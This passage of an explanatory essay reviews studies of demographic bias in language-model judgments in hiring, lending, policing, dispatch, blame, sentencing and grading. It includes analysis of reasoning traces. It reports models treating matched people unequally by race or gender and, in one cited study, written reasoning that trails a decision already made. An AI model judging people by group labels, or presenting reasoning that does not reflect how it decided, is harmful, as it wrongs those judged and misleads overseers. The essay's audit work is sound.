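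The same equation works if a feature of the job replaces the clue. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compares job advertisements written in "agentic" language, which stresses ambition and independence, with advertisements in "communal" language, which stresses cooperation. Across six models acting as recruiters, agentic wording lowered women's scores by 0.82 on a ten-point scale and left men's unchanged. The effect disappeared when the models played job seekers and rated their own interest. The recruiter effect is more than ten times the largest interaction in the table above, so the wording of an advertisement may matter more than any unequal weighting of what is in the file, though it isn't itself unequal weighting of a clue about the person.

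### When a group comes last

*White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) reports a result that seems to be about how race and education combine. Chupilkin had 18 models from 12 developers rate applicants from 0 to 100 for a loan, a final job interview and a flat. Each prompt stated the applicant's gender, race, age group and citizenship, and whether they had a degree. Every model rated each of the 32 combinations ten times in each setting, for a total of 17,280 ratings.

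In hiring, white men without degrees averaged 92.71, the lowest of the eight groups formed by gender, race and education. Black women with degrees had the highest average, 3.66 points more. They also scored higher than white men without degrees for loans and housing. Women, Black applicants and people with degrees also did better when Chupilkin looked at each feature separately.

One might read this as evidence that models hold a missing degree against white men in particular. The gap between the two groups can't show that. White men without degrees and Black women with degrees are opposites, differing in all three features. A two-way interaction raises or lowers the score according to whether two features go together, for example if being Black and having a degree is worth more than the two separately. In the lowest group all three favoured features are absent, and in the highest all three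 are present, so in both groups each pair of features matches. Centred on the averages, each two-way interaction therefore adds the same amount to both groups and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. This leaves

gap = effect of gender + effect of race + effect of degree + three-way term

where the last term is what remains if the interaction between two features depends on the third. Chupilkin's figures fit this closely:

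| Setting | Gender | Race | Degree | Sum | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 0.53 | 0.94 | 1.54 | 3.01 | 2.94 |
| Hiring | 0.37 | 1.14 | 2.13 | 3.64 | 3.66 |
| Rental housing | 0.72 | 1.62 | 1.22 | 3.56 | 3.56 |

The three main effects account for almost the whole gap in every setting. If models slightly favour women, Black applicants and graduates, then applicants who are none of these will tend to come last even if a degree is worth the same to everyone. Chupilkin is right that comparing only men with women, or only Black with white applicants, would miss how the disadvantages add up. The finding is about unequal treatment, but it doesn't show that models give a degree different weight depending on the applicant's group.

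Finding out whether a degree counts more for one race requires the averages of all eight groups. Chupilkin prints only the lowest and the highest and shows the others as dots on a chart. The printed figures don't settle the question, as the two invented sets of hiring averages below show. Each entry gives the score without a degree and then with one.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 92.71 → 95.25 | 92.71 → 94.95 |
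| White women | 92.88 → 95.60 | 93.48 → 95.30 |
| Black men | 94.26 → 95.76 | 93.96 → 96.36 |
| Black women | 94.61 → 96.37 | 94.31 → 96.37 |
| Average weight of a degree, white | 2.63 | 2.03 |
| Average weight of a degree, Black | 1.63 | 2.23 |

Both versions reproduce Chupilkin's overall average, three main effects, and lowest and highest scores. In one, a degree raises white applicants' scores by a point more than Black applicants', and in the other it raises Black applicants' scores slightly more.

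The published ranking puts white men without degrees last and Black women with degrees first, so a degree could have added anywhere from about 1.3 points less for Black applicants than for white ones to about 0.2 points more. This rules out a large extra reward for Black graduates but leaves equal weight possible. Chupilkin offers his data on request, and checking it would quickly settle the question.

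### Scores that have no room to move

Equal weights can look unequal when scores are near the top of the scale. Suppose a credential is worth 10 points for every candidate on a scale capped at 100, but group A starts at 95 and group B at 85. Group A can rise only to 100, so the credential seems to be worth 5 points for A and 10 for B.

The hiring ratings in Chupilkin's experiment were close to this limit. They averaged 94.68, and 14% were exactly 100, probably because the invented applicant had eight years of relevant experience and every essential skill. The three main effects alone would put Black women with degrees at 96.50, but their average was 96.37. Housing showed a similar shortfall of 0.11 points, and credit, where no rating reached 100, showed none. These shortfalls are tiny, but a ceiling would produce this pattern. The usual precaution is to test applicants of middling quality,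 whose scores can move in both directions.

Some models can look neutral because they give everybody nearly the same score. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, tested eight AI platforms, some in both a fast and a slower version, with résumés for jobs in finance, human resources and fraud prevention. For two of the résumés, the fast version of xAI's Grok gave all named versions the same average score as the nameless original. When Webster submitted all three résumés for the human resources job, it gave 92 to the human resources candidate's, 92 to the fraud candidate's and 89 to the finance candidate's. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave them 83, 61 and 24.

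A model that gives a clue no weight can't weigh it unequally, so a b3 of zero means little without a b1 that is clearly above zero. (These were free consumer versions from 2025, and current models may discriminate better between candidates.)

Nearly constant scores also inflate standardised effect sizes, which divide a difference by the spread of the scores. An effect of 0.8 counts as large, and Webster's largest was 6.9, against white men applying for the human resources job. It came from a difference of 6.3 points in scores that otherwise hardly varied. Another model had a difference of 14.9 points against the same group but a smaller standardised effect. Auditors should therefore report the difference in raw points as well.

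### Yes-or-no answers

Many systems prompt a model only for a yes-or-no decision on whether to shortlist someone. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, measured how much information this loses. They wrote a basic résumé for each of 14 jobs in India, then removed up to three required qualifications or added up to three preferred ones to make variants, for a total of 210 résumés. Four open-weight models judged each résumé 20 times in each of several formats.

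For a software engineering job, removing three required qualifications lowered one model's average score from 72.0 to 59.5, while adding three preferred ones instead raised it to 81.2. The model shortlisted all three versions every time. Across the jobs, removing three required qualifications lowered the average score in 93% to 100% of cases and the shortlisting rate in 14% to 86%, depending on the model.

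Differences in weight are even harder to detect with yes-or-no answers. Roy and colleagues tested whether a model weighted three qualifications unequally, in 56 combinations of job and model. Using scores, they found significant differences between required qualifications in 39 combinations and between preferred qualifications in 27. Using yes-or-no answers, those counts fell to 15 and 1. The study compared qualifications rather than groups, but the same loss of sensitivity would affect a comparison of one qualification's weight between groups.

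Verdicts can also differ between groups when the weights are equal, if one group starts closer to the threshold. It is therefore best to collect scores to measure weights and verdicts to measure consequences. No single cutoff converts scores into verdicts for every model. In Roy and colleagues' experiment, the score that best separated a model's own acceptances from its rejections was 53 for one model and 73 for two others.

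### Finding something by looking everywhere

An auditor who tests many clues, groups and models will find some apparent differences by chance. At the usual 5% significance threshold, 20 independent tests where no effect exists have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result. The freelance experiment has around fifty interactions between its features and gender, ethnicity and education, so two or three of the significant ones could be due to chance. Hoffmann and colleagues report too many interactions for Arabic names for chance to explain them all, but any single one deserves some caution.

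Roy and colleagues give an example that looks like unequal weighting. They put 80 Indian names on each résumé, half with surnames associated with the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups that India's constitution specially protects. One model scored "Pooja Nadar" and "Pooja Duraisamy" at 85 each on the full résumé for an engineering job. With two qualifications missing from the résumé, the score for Nadar, whose surname is in the protected category, fell 30 points to 55, while Duraisamy's fell 7 points to 78.

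But Roy and colleagues picked this pair out afterwards from a very large number of possible pairs. They also found a pair in which a different model cut "Sneha Jha" from 88 to 55 but "Sneha Yadav" only to 78, even though Yadav was the surname they had placed in the protected category. Across all the names, they found no significant difference between the surname groups. With 80 names per résumé and scores that vary from run to run, some pairs are bound to have very different scores, so a striking pair isn't evidence of unequal treatment until someone repeats the result many times with other names.

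In a parallel test with names common in the United States, Roy and colleagues compared groups on the full résumé and again with three requirements missing. One model, Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra, had 29 significant differences between groups, and the other three had none. This design had the four cells needed to measure unequal weight, but they tested each version of the résumé separately and didn't test whether the gap between groups changed from one to the other. Finding a significant gap on the weaker résumé but not on the full one doesn't prove that the gap changed, because a gap of 4.9 points may fall just short of significance while one of 5.1 passes.

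Statisticians have several ways to correct for running many tests. The strictest common one, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. The Holm method, which Roy and colleagues used, gives the same protection while missing fewer real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg method allows a small share of the findings to be false. Vohra and Ravikiran applied the Benjamini–Hochberg method to 36 planned comparisons between groups, and none was statistically significant after the correction.

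Chupilkin tested each of five features separately in 18 models and three settings, without correcting for multiple comparisons. Of these 270 tests, 154 were significant. Chance alone would produce about 14, so most of the effects must be real, but one model's result for one feature is not reliable on its own.

### How the prompt signals the group

Hoffmann and colleagues used first names, while Chupilkin stated race and gender outright. Tonneau and colleagues compared cues using 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, legal or salary advice, and their findings suggest that the choice of cue can determine the result. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task they tested, at least two cues produced clearly opposite results on whether Black or white users did better, and the same was true of men and women. An auditor who used only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of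 cues on the direction of the racial gap 32.4% of the time, and on that of the gender gap 22.6% of the time.

Part of the reason is that a model may not connect a name with a group. When Tonneau and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to infer the user's race, it answered "Black" for 99% of the prompts that said the user was Black, but for only 9% to 36% of those with a name typical of Black Americans, depending on the list of names. It could also answer "unknown", so these figures may understate how often it connected a name with a group. If a model recognizes the group in a third of cases and treats the groups alike in the rest, a true difference in weight of 20 points will appear as a difference of about 7. Small interactions measured with names, such as those for freelancers, could therefore understate larger ones.

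Dialect creates a different problem because it changes the text the model is meant to judge. Tonneau and colleagues found that a prompt's readability affected the answers in all nine combinations. OLMo 2 never inferred from African American Vernacular English that a user was Black, yet its answers changed more with dialect than any other model's. If a credential counts for less when an applicant describes it in dialect, the model may be responding to the applicant's group or to the wording, and b3 alone can't separate the two.

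They advise using several realistic cues and reporting the result for each, instead of a single pooled figure. For unequal weights, this means estimating b3 once with stated labels, once with names and, where it makes sense, once with dialect. An interaction with the same sign for every cue would be much better evidence than a larger one found with a single cue.

Studies that signal demographic group in different ways can produce similar estimates even when their headline findings conflict. Chupilkin used stated labels and found that models favoured Black job applicants by 1.14 points on a 100-point scale. Vohra and Ravikiran used names and reported no demographic difference that remained after correction, but before correction their estimate also favoured Black job applicants, by 0.047 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Each estimate is a little over 1% of its scale's range. Both are main effects,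 so they don't show whether models give the same credential equal weight for every group.

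## Suspicion, blame and credit for the same act

An act usually can't be divided into separate facts the way a résumé can. For example, it is hard to edit a video of a man on a porch to remove only the detail that made him look suspicious. Researchers who study how models judge acts have therefore either compared similar acts by different people or kept the whole act the same and changed who did it.

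### Doorbell videos and the police

Jain and colleagues compared real events, using 928 videos from Amazon Ring cameras around Los Angeles, San Francisco and New York in 2019. Each video showed one person near a home. Hired annotators recorded the person's skin tone, gender and activity, and census data supplied the neighbourhood's racial make-up. GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet saw up to ten frames from each video and answered separately whether a crime was happening and whether someone should call the police. All three models are several generations old, so the results don't describe current products.

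The answers to the two questions were often inconsistent. The annotators saw a theft or break-in in 39% of the videos. Gemini never answered that a crime was happening, but it recommended calling the police 46% of the time overall and 38.5% of the time when the video showed no crime. This mismatch is one of the two things Jain and colleagues mean by norm inconsistency.

The other half concerns neighbourhoods. When a video showed a crime, Gemini recommended the police in 64.7% of its responses for majority-white areas and 51.8% for other areas. When there was no crime, the two rates were almost equal:

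| Gemini's "yes" rate | No crime | Crime | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-white areas | 38.1% | 64.7% | 26.6 points |
| Other areas | 39.2% | 51.8% | 12.6 points |

The last column shows the weight of a visible crime, which was 14 points greater in white areas. This is an interaction effect like the ones in the hiring experiments. GPT-4 and Claude showed no significant interaction.

When Jain and colleagues controlled for other features of the videos and the areas, the direction reversed. GPT-4 would recommend calling the police 31 points less often in an entirely white area than in one with no white residents, and Gemini 16 points less often. The estimated difference for Claude was 9 points in the same direction, but it wasn't statistically significant.

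Both results can hold, because they answer different questions. The 64.7% and 51.8% cover only the videos with crimes, while the controlled estimates average over all videos. The controlled estimates also compare areas that match in home ownership, income, home prices and age, and real white areas differ from others in many of these ways. For instance, Gemini recommended the police more often where more residents owned their homes, by 22 points between an area with no owners and one with only owners. Suppose one area is 80% white and 75% owner-occupied, and another is 30% white and 40% owner-occupied. The racial difference lowers Gemini's rate in the first area by about 8 points, the difference in ownership raises it by about 8, and the raw rates come out the same. (These areas are invented. Jain and colleagues don't break the reversal down, so ownership may be only part of the reason.)

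The visitor's skin tone mattered less than the neighbourhood and had no significant effect on GPT-4 or Claude. Gemini recommended calling the police about 6 percentage points less often for darker-skinned people, apparently because it gave more non-committal answers about them. It is also unclear who is worse off because of the neighbourhood gap. A call to the police harms an innocent visitor but helps a resident whose parcel is being stolen, and neither has to belong to the area's majority.

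The explanations differed as well. In white areas, GPT-4 more often mentioned delivery workers and their equipment, including a "high visibility vest". In other areas, Gemini more often used phrases such as "casing the property" and "could contain burglary tools". The models treated clothes as evidence: one GPT-4 answer took the vest as a sign that the person was a worker, and one Gemini answer said a hoodie and sunglasses at night made someone trying a door seem more suspicious. But Jain and colleagues found the contrasting phrases by searching all the common three- to five-word sequences for those whose frequency differed most between areas, and some of those differences would arise by chance.

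The bigger problem, again, is that different videos are not identical evidence. If the thefts filmed in white areas are more blatant, a model that weighed everything evenly would still recommend calling the police more often there. The controls explained only 10% to 37% of the variation in the models' recommendations, so clothing, posture and objects that the controls left out could explain much of the rest. There is no obvious way to fix this with the same footage, because changing how white a neighbourhood looks would probably change other things that the model responds to, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge.

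### The same clothes and the same call

Generated images avoid some of this difficulty. Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024), in *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, used the image generator Midjourney to make four nearly identical versions of each of 50 scenes, one each with a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman. They tested four early open models, so these results also describe older models.

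Those models often described the same clothes differently depending on who wore them. All four tended to call a man in hospital scrubs a doctor and a woman in scrubs a nurse. When the clothing was an orange prison jumpsuit, all four associated the Black man with crime in their descriptions and stories, and none did so for the white woman. One wrote in the white woman's voice that the suit "makes me feel like a hard worker and professional". Three of the four also associated the white man with crime, so race can't be the whole explanation.

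Direct questions about crime, however, showed no significant racial difference in any of the models. Fraser and Kiritchenko asked, for example, whether the person in an ambiguous scene was a burglar or the home-owner. A hoodie was even among the images that got Black people the highest ratings for social status, contrary to what the porch example would suggest. But the test used only ten crime-related scenes, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

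For *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, researchers in China and Brazil wrote 15 emergency calls in two versions each. Because the calls were text, the two versions could match exactly except for a single cue. In five calls, one version included a sign that someone was Muslim, such as a headscarf, and the other didn't. In another five, the caller described the suspect as a Black man in one version and didn't mention race in the other. In the last five, a person was male in one version and female in the other. Eleven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated the urgency of each call on a five-level scale, from no police response to an immediate specialised one. Each model rated each version 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin, for a total of 19,800 ratings.

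As noted earlier, the cues mattered mainly in ambiguous calls, where nobody reported violence in progress. There they had effects in both directions, shown here in levels of urgency:

| Call | Cue | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man leaves a backpack in a subway station | Muslim | +0.385 | +0.227 |
| A man with a backpack stands near a monument | Muslim | −0.233 | −0.261 |
| A drunk man harasses people outside a bar | Black man | +0.116 | +0.062 (not significant) |
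| A man follows the caller home | Black man | −0.220 | −0.110 (not significant) |
| A bicycle disappears overnight | Black man | −0.029 (not significant) | +0.022 (not significant) |
| A stranger follows the caller home | Female victim, not male | +0.267 | +0.368 |
| A neighbour has bruises after a fight | Female victim, not male | +0.091 | +0.202 |

The rise in urgency for the abandoned backpack appeared in nine of the eleven models in English. The fall for the man at the monument came mostly from a few models. Claude lowered the urgency by 1.7 levels in English and by 2 in Mandarin, while most of the others hardly changed it or raised it slightly.

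One possible reason for the opposite signs is that the cue may also affect how the model judges the caller. A man standing near a monument has done nothing, so a caller who mentions his turban may sound prejudiced, and a model might take the report less seriously. An abandoned bag is a possible danger whoever reports it. The same reasoning would fit the two calls about a Black man, since the drunk man's behaviour is plain to see, while being followed is partly the caller's interpretation. The design can't test this guess, because the calls about race had no version with a white man. A model that became less alarmed whenever a caller described a suspect's race, including a white suspect's, would have produced the same result for the man following the caller home.

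The audit's significance tests also make the results look firmer than they are. The 30 runs of a call used the same story with ten different openings and closings, so they show that a model responds consistently to that story. They are much weaker evidence of how it would respond to other stories about Muslims and bags.

### The same misconduct and the same crime

In the emergency calls someone else reports the act, but in *Harsher on Male?* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2026) the wrongdoer describes it. The paper's 1,298 first-person accounts of bad behaviour read like posts from people seeking advice. In one, the narrator keeps bees with a partner, has spent the money for the bees' winter sugar on something else, and asks whether this was reasonable. Each account had one version beginning "I am a man" and another beginning "I am a woman". Ten models from 2025 and 2026 responded, and Gemini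 3 Pro scored the responses.

In accounts about couples, the models were harsher on men. They put the full blame on the narrator 23 percentage points more often when he was a man, and this gap ranged from 7.5 points for Kimi 2.5 to 37 for Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro. They also used about 3.3 more punitive words for men, treated men's behaviour as 0.40 points more severe on a five-point scale, and showed women more sympathy.

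In accounts about strangers and colleagues, the blame gap was only 6 points, and severity ratings differed by only about 0.04 points on average. The tone could differ even when the judgment was the same. In one pair of accounts, the narrator had demanded that someone with a wide load move out of a narrow passage. GPT-5.4 told both narrators that they were in the wrong, but told only the man that he came across as "entitled, not professional".

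Part of the difference between the two kinds of account may come from the study design. In the accounts about couples, changing the narrator from a man to a woman also changed the partner from a woman to a man. A model that was simply more protective of women would blame the men more. The dispatch audit did find higher urgency for female victims. In the other accounts, only the narrator's gender changed, so the 6-point gap is better evidence of a double standard for wrongdoers.

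Physical danger may explain a little of the larger gap, because a man who bullies his girlfriend may usually be more dangerous than a woman who bullies her boyfriend. If so, the gap should be widest for minor violence. That was true of severity ratings, but the gap in blame was narrowest for minor violence, at 19 points, and widest for invasions of privacy, at 26.

Gemini 3 Pro scored the responses, but its scores may be biased because it was also one of the ten models and had a 22-point blame gap of its own. Si and colleagues repeated the scoring with GPT-5.4 and got the same direction in 97.5% of comparisons, but GPT-5.4 had a 22-point gap too. A more reassuring check used three human annotators, who compared 200 pairs of responses without being told the narrator's gender. Their majority judgment matched Gemini's scoring on blame in 78% of pairs.

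Courts quantify blame as prison sentences, which makes it easier to compare. *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and changed one detail at a time, such as the defendant's sex, the victim's age or the judge's religion, to produce 177,100 versions of the facts. Sixteen models, mostly small or medium-sized and none current, then predicted prison sentences. Comparing versions of the same case gives the average effect of each detail.

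Hu and colleagues report that models which responded to a defendant's sex were generally more lenient to women, as human judges have been in earlier research. Their estimates are more mixed. Changing the defendant from a man to a woman shortened the sentence by about 4% in the larger Qwen2.5 model and 3% in GLM-4, but lengthened it by about 11% in the smaller Qwen2.5 model and in Gemini Flash 1.5, and by 4% to 6% in two others. In several models, defendants from ethnic minorities got shorter sentences than members of the Han majority, by about 12% in Gemini Flash 1.5. GLM-4 showed no significant difference at the 5% level.

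It is unclear how much weight these figures deserve. The models' predictions were off from the real sentences by more than five years on average, and they also changed with details irrelevant to the crime. Gemini Flash 1.5 gave sentences about 12% longer when the judge was penniless than when the judge had a million in savings, a larger effect than that of the defendant's sex.

### The same answer from different students

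A correct answer to a maths problem is less open to interpretation than a crime or a quarrel. *Veracity Bias and Beyond* (Zhou and Di Eugenio, 2025) used such answers to separate two ways a model might respond to a student's race.

In the first experiment, a model saw a correct and an incorrect answer and had to guess the demographic group of the student who wrote each. The prompt gave no basis for a guess. In maths, all five models linked wrong answers with Black students more than with any other group. The share of wrong answers they assigned to Black students exceeded the share of correct ones by 20 to 38 percentage points. The pattern was less uniform in programming, where GPT-4o and Llama 3 linked wrong answers most strongly with white students. Few models declined to guess. GPT-4o did so most often, in 14% of the maths cases and 28% of the programming cases.

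These guesses show what the models associated with each group, which is close to a starting belief, but not whether the models would mark a Black student's correct answer as wrong. The second experiment tested this by having four of the models grade identical work with different names and ethnicities attached.

The differences were much smaller and did not all favour the same group. In maths, the largest was GPT-4o grading the Black student above the white student on 8% of answers, and no racial difference was statistically significant. In essays, GPT-4o and Llama 3 graded the Hispanic student above the Asian student 13.3% of the time. The significant gender differences favoured women. Claude 3 Sonnet was the most consistent, and changing the student's race never changed its maths grades.

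Some of this is probably chance. When Zhou and Di Eugenio replaced the student's details with meaningless placeholders, GPT-4o still changed 9% of its maths grades, and Gemini 1.5 Pro changed more essay grades than it did when the student's race varied. The study also seems to have used only about 30 essays, because every percentage reported for them is a multiple of one-thirtieth. If so, the 6.7% differences marked as significant for two models come from two essays each, which is too few to be significant.

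In one grading example, Emily and Ebony both solved 19 − 3 = 2 + *r* and got 14. The model marked Emily's answer correct but Ebony's incorrect, explaining that the correct answer was 14. A low opinion of Ebony's ability couldn't justify this, since anyone can check the answer. This is a single example, however, and asking for explanations had almost no effect on how often the grades changed. Explanations did generally reduce the bias in guessing who wrote what.

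### Why the directions differ

These results don't consistently favour any one group. A Muslim man fared worse with an abandoned bag but better near a monument. Models blamed men more than women for the same misconduct, but several gave women longer sentences for the same crime. Chupilkin's hiring ratings were lowest for white men without degrees. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* tested four open-weight models and found no racial or sex difference that survived correction for multiple tests. It used only six cases, so it couldn't rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points in decisions about opioids.

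Stereotypes can explain the bag, the jumpsuit and the wrong maths answers. They could also explain why models are harsher on men, since people often think of men as more aggressive. They can't easily explain why describing a suspect as a Black man made a call less urgent. Overcorrection could explain that result, if companies have trained their models so firmly against one prejudice that they err in the opposite direction, but it doesn't explain the bag.

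Si and colleagues compared the small model Qwen3-4B before and after it was trained to follow instructions. In accounts of couples, the gap between men and women in how often they got full blame was 7.5 points in the base (untrained) version and 25.6 in the trained one. The base version rarely gave anyone full blame, so it had less room for a gap, and in the other accounts the gap grew only from 9.9 to 12.9 points. The training may well have added to the harshness towards men, but the base version already showed some of it.

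Both directions may occur because a group label matters most when the facts leave the answer open, and the setting determines which way the label shifts the judgment. The first part has fairly good support. The labels hardly affected judgments of emergency calls about obvious violence, and the gaps that Si and colleagues found tended to shrink as the misconduct became more severe. The second part is plausible for systems that learn from text, since writing about a Muslim man and an unattended bag is often about terrorism, while writing about a Muslim man whom a stranger reports for standing still is often about prejudice. But this explanation could be made to fit almost any result after the fact. It would be more convincing if someone used it to correctly predict the direction of the effect in new scenes before testing them.

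The results could also arise because models respond to almost any added detail when a case is unclear. The effect of the judge's savings is some evidence for this. Auditors could test it by adding details that carry no stereotype, such as the colour of the suspect's car, and measuring how much the answers change.

The format of the audit might also matter. Vohra and Ravikiran list earlier hiring audits that had conflicting results despite using the same one-at-a-time design. Some found favouritism towards women and minorities, while others found penalties against minority applicants. They also cite a 2026 study in which the direction of the bias reversed between older and newer models. They suspected that differences in format caused much of the disagreement, but when they compared two formats for hiring, the racial gap barely changed. The format varies far more among the studies of acts,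 from choosing a level of urgency to writing paragraphs of advice, and nobody has tested how much that matters.

### Verdicts and weights

Most of these studies show that a group label changed the verdict, not that it changed the weight of the evidence. Showing unequal weight takes the same evidence for both groups and a version of the case without the clue, and none of them fully provides both:

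| Study | Is the evidence the same for both groups? | Does the clue's presence or strength vary? |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | No, the videos differ | Yes, crime or no crime |
| Fraser and Kiritchenko | Nearly | No |
| Dispatch audit | Yes | No |
| Si and colleagues | Yes, but the partner's gender changes in accounts about couples | Partly, three levels of severity |
| Hu and colleagues | Yes | Not reported by group |
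| Zhou and Di Eugenio (grading) | Yes | Not reported by group |

A model could therefore produce nearly all the gaps in verdicts while giving the evidence equal weight for every group. A model that expects doctors to be men will call a man in scrubs a doctor and a woman in scrubs a nurse, even if scrubs count equally for both. Results for combined identities need the same care. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) points out that Muslim women can fare worse than a comparison by sex or religion alone would suggest, simply because the separate effects of sex and religion add up.

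The severity levels in the study by Si and colleagues come closest to measuring weight with matched evidence. If the gap between men and women shrinks as the misconduct gets worse, each step up in severity adds more blame for women than for men. That would be unequal weight in the opposite direction from the average gap, but it may also be a ceiling effect. GPT-5.4 already gave men full blame for 90% of the accounts about couples, so severe misconduct could add little.

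The dispatch calls would be easy to extend into a proper test. A caller could report that a white man or a Black man had followed her home, and in half of the calls add that he had tried her door handle. If that detail raised the urgency rating by a full level for one man and half a level for the other, and neither rating had reached the top of the scale, the model would be giving the same act different weight.

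## What the model's written reasoning shows and hides

A model's written reasoning can reveal unequal weighting in fewer runs than such a test needs, but not reliably enough to replace the test. Writing out its reasons before answering sometimes keeps a model from holding a detail against one man and excusing it in another. When it doesn't, someone who reads the reasoning trace can sometimes spot the inconsistency.

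### Flips with and without reasoning

Pan and colleagues tested whether reasoning makes judgments more consistent. They used three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B, QwQ-32B, and a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger reasoning model, R1. Each model answered a yes-or-no question about both halves of every counterfactual pair, once after reasoning and once without it. The question was whether the person earns more than $50,000 a year, whether the defendant will reoffend within two years, or whether the person will default on their next credit card payment. To prevent reasoning, Pan and colleagues started the model's reply with an empty reasoning block, so the model wrote only the answer.

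These are the results for all 41,404 pairs:

| | Same answer to both halves, with reasoning | Different answers, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer to both halves, without reasoning | 37,208 | 3,508 |
| Different answers, without reasoning | 620 | 68 |

Reasoning created 3,508 flips and removed 620. The flip rate was about 1.7% without reasoning and 8.6% with it, and it rose for every combination of model and data set. In a smaller replication with one model from Google and one from Meta, reasoning created 614 flips and removed 82.

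Part of this increase is less serious than it looks, because some of the models gave nearly everyone the same answer when they couldn't reason. In 4,981 of 5,000 pairs, QwQ predicted that neither version of the defendant would reoffend. The DeepSeek model predicted no default for either version in 4,971 of 4,995 pairs, and it refused to answer most of the questions about reoffending. A model that answers "no" for everyone can't flip, but only because its answers don't depend on the evidence. Qwen3 is a fairer test because it gave a mixture of answers both with and without reasoning. Reasoning made it less consistent too, raising its flip rate from 2.1% to 7.9% for income, from 2.9% to 6.9% for reoffending and from 0.5% to 2.1% for default.

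The ratio of created to removed flips isn't evidence of prejudice, because there were far more agreeing pairs to split than flips to remove. Reasoning removed 90% of the 688 flips that existed without it and split only 8.6% of the 40,716 pairs that had agreed. Pan and colleagues calculated that if reasoning changed the answer to each half of a pair independently, created flips would still outnumber removed ones in every setting, and there would be two to seven times as many created flips as they observed. The higher flip rate is still evidence of inconsistency, whatever its cause.

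### Cutting the trace short

To see when the two halves of a pair part ways, Pan and colleagues divided each trace into ten pieces of equal length. They gave the model the question and the first piece of its own trace, closed the reasoning block there and made it answer at once. Then they did the same with the first two pieces, the first three, and so on up to the whole trace. (Lanham and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023 to find out whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning.) At each cut, Pan and colleagues recorded the probability of "yes" as against "no" and compared the two halves:

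gap after *k* pieces = P(yes) for version A after *k* pieces − P(yes) for version B after *k* pieces

In pairs where reasoning made the two answers differ, the average size of the gap grew over the trace, from 0.02 without reasoning to 0.84 at the end. Typically, one answer stayed the same throughout while the other gradually changed to the opposite. In pairs where reasoning made the two answers agree, the gap shrank from 0.14 to 0.02.

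Pan and colleagues give an example of two descriptions from the income data that differ only in sex. Without reasoning, Qwen3-32B gave the same answer for the man and the woman. With reasoning, it gave opposite answers, and the final probabilities were 0.82 apart. Pan and colleagues highlight phrases in the traces that they consider gender-biased. These phrases make the example persuasive, but they may not have changed the answer. Cutting the trace just before and just after a phrase would test this better, and splitting the trace into ten equal pieces is too coarse for that.

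The method does show that these traces affect the answers, since the model answers differently depending on where its reasoning stops. This isn't true of every kind of decision. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, studied how open-weight reasoning models decide whether to refuse a request. They could predict the decision from the model's internal state at the first token (word or part of a word) of its reasoning. In such a case, the model has already decided before it writes most of the reasoning that appears to lead to the decision.

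Pan and colleagues sorted the pairs by their final answers, so the pairs with different answers had to have a large gap at the end. By the last piece, a model has usually written down its conclusion, which makes the matching answer almost certain even if the decision was close. A gap of 0.84 therefore means that two particular traces reached firm and opposite conclusions, not that the model would answer "yes" 84 percentage points more often for one group if it reasoned about the same case a hundred times.

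### Bias or instability

Pan and colleagues interpret the growing gap as bias that spreads through the trace. The gap could also arise because long reasoning is sensitive to any small change in the question. One different word could slightly change the first sentence and then the argument, until two traces that began almost identically reach opposite answers. If so, replacing "40 hours per week" with "41 hours per week" might flip the answer about as often as replacing "male" with "female".

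A control edit, a change of similar size unrelated to the person's group, would help show whether the answers flip because of the group or because the wording changed. Pan and colleagues don't include one. They point out that their models always chose the most probable next word, which rules out random sampling as the cause of the flips. But a model run this way can still change its answer whenever anything in the question changes.

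The direction of the flips helps a little. If reasoning made a model harder on one group, the created flips should mostly go one way. Overall they are close to even: in 1,638 pairs only the male or white version got a "yes", and in 1,870 only the female or non-white version did. But this total mixes three questions, and "yes" is flattering in one of them and damaging in the other two. The picture changes when they are separated. Each cell gives the number of created flips in each direction:

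| Who alone got a "yes" | Qwen3 | QwQ | DeepSeek model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns over $50,000: man / woman | 186 / 176 | 231 / 212 | 337 / 309 |
| Will reoffend: white / non-white | 170 / 174 | 82 / 269 | 63 / 116 |
| Will default: man / woman | 61 / 44 | 232 / 363 | 276 / 207 |

The income flips look like instability. All three models split them almost evenly, even though the idea that men earn more is a very familiar stereotype. In the reoffending flips, by contrast, QwQ predicted reoffending for only the non-white version more than three times as often as for only the white version, and the DeepSeek model leaned the same way. Chance would almost never produce splits that uneven. With reasoning, QwQ predicted reoffending 3.7 percentage points more often for non-white defendants than for otherwise identical white ones, compared with 0.3 points without reasoning. The credit flips show no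 common pattern, as QwQ leaned towards predicting that women would default and the DeepSeek model towards predicting that men would.

(A control edit would still be useful for the reoffending result. The descriptions called each defendant either "White" or "Non-White", and the second is an odd way to describe a person. The models may have responded partly to that.)

As a control in their urn experiment, Arnold and colleagues gave some participants irrelevant descriptions, such as being left-handed or tall. The models dismissed more reports from these participants than from those with no description, so part of any label's effect comes from simply having a label. Race had a much larger effect. In one comparison, the model dismissed 13% of reports from an undescribed participant, 17% from a white schoolboy and 77% from a Black schoolboy.

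When Arnold and colleagues raised the smaller GPT-5.6 model's reasoning effort from low to high, the racial gap in dismissals widened from 21 to 39 percentage points.

### Why other measures disagree

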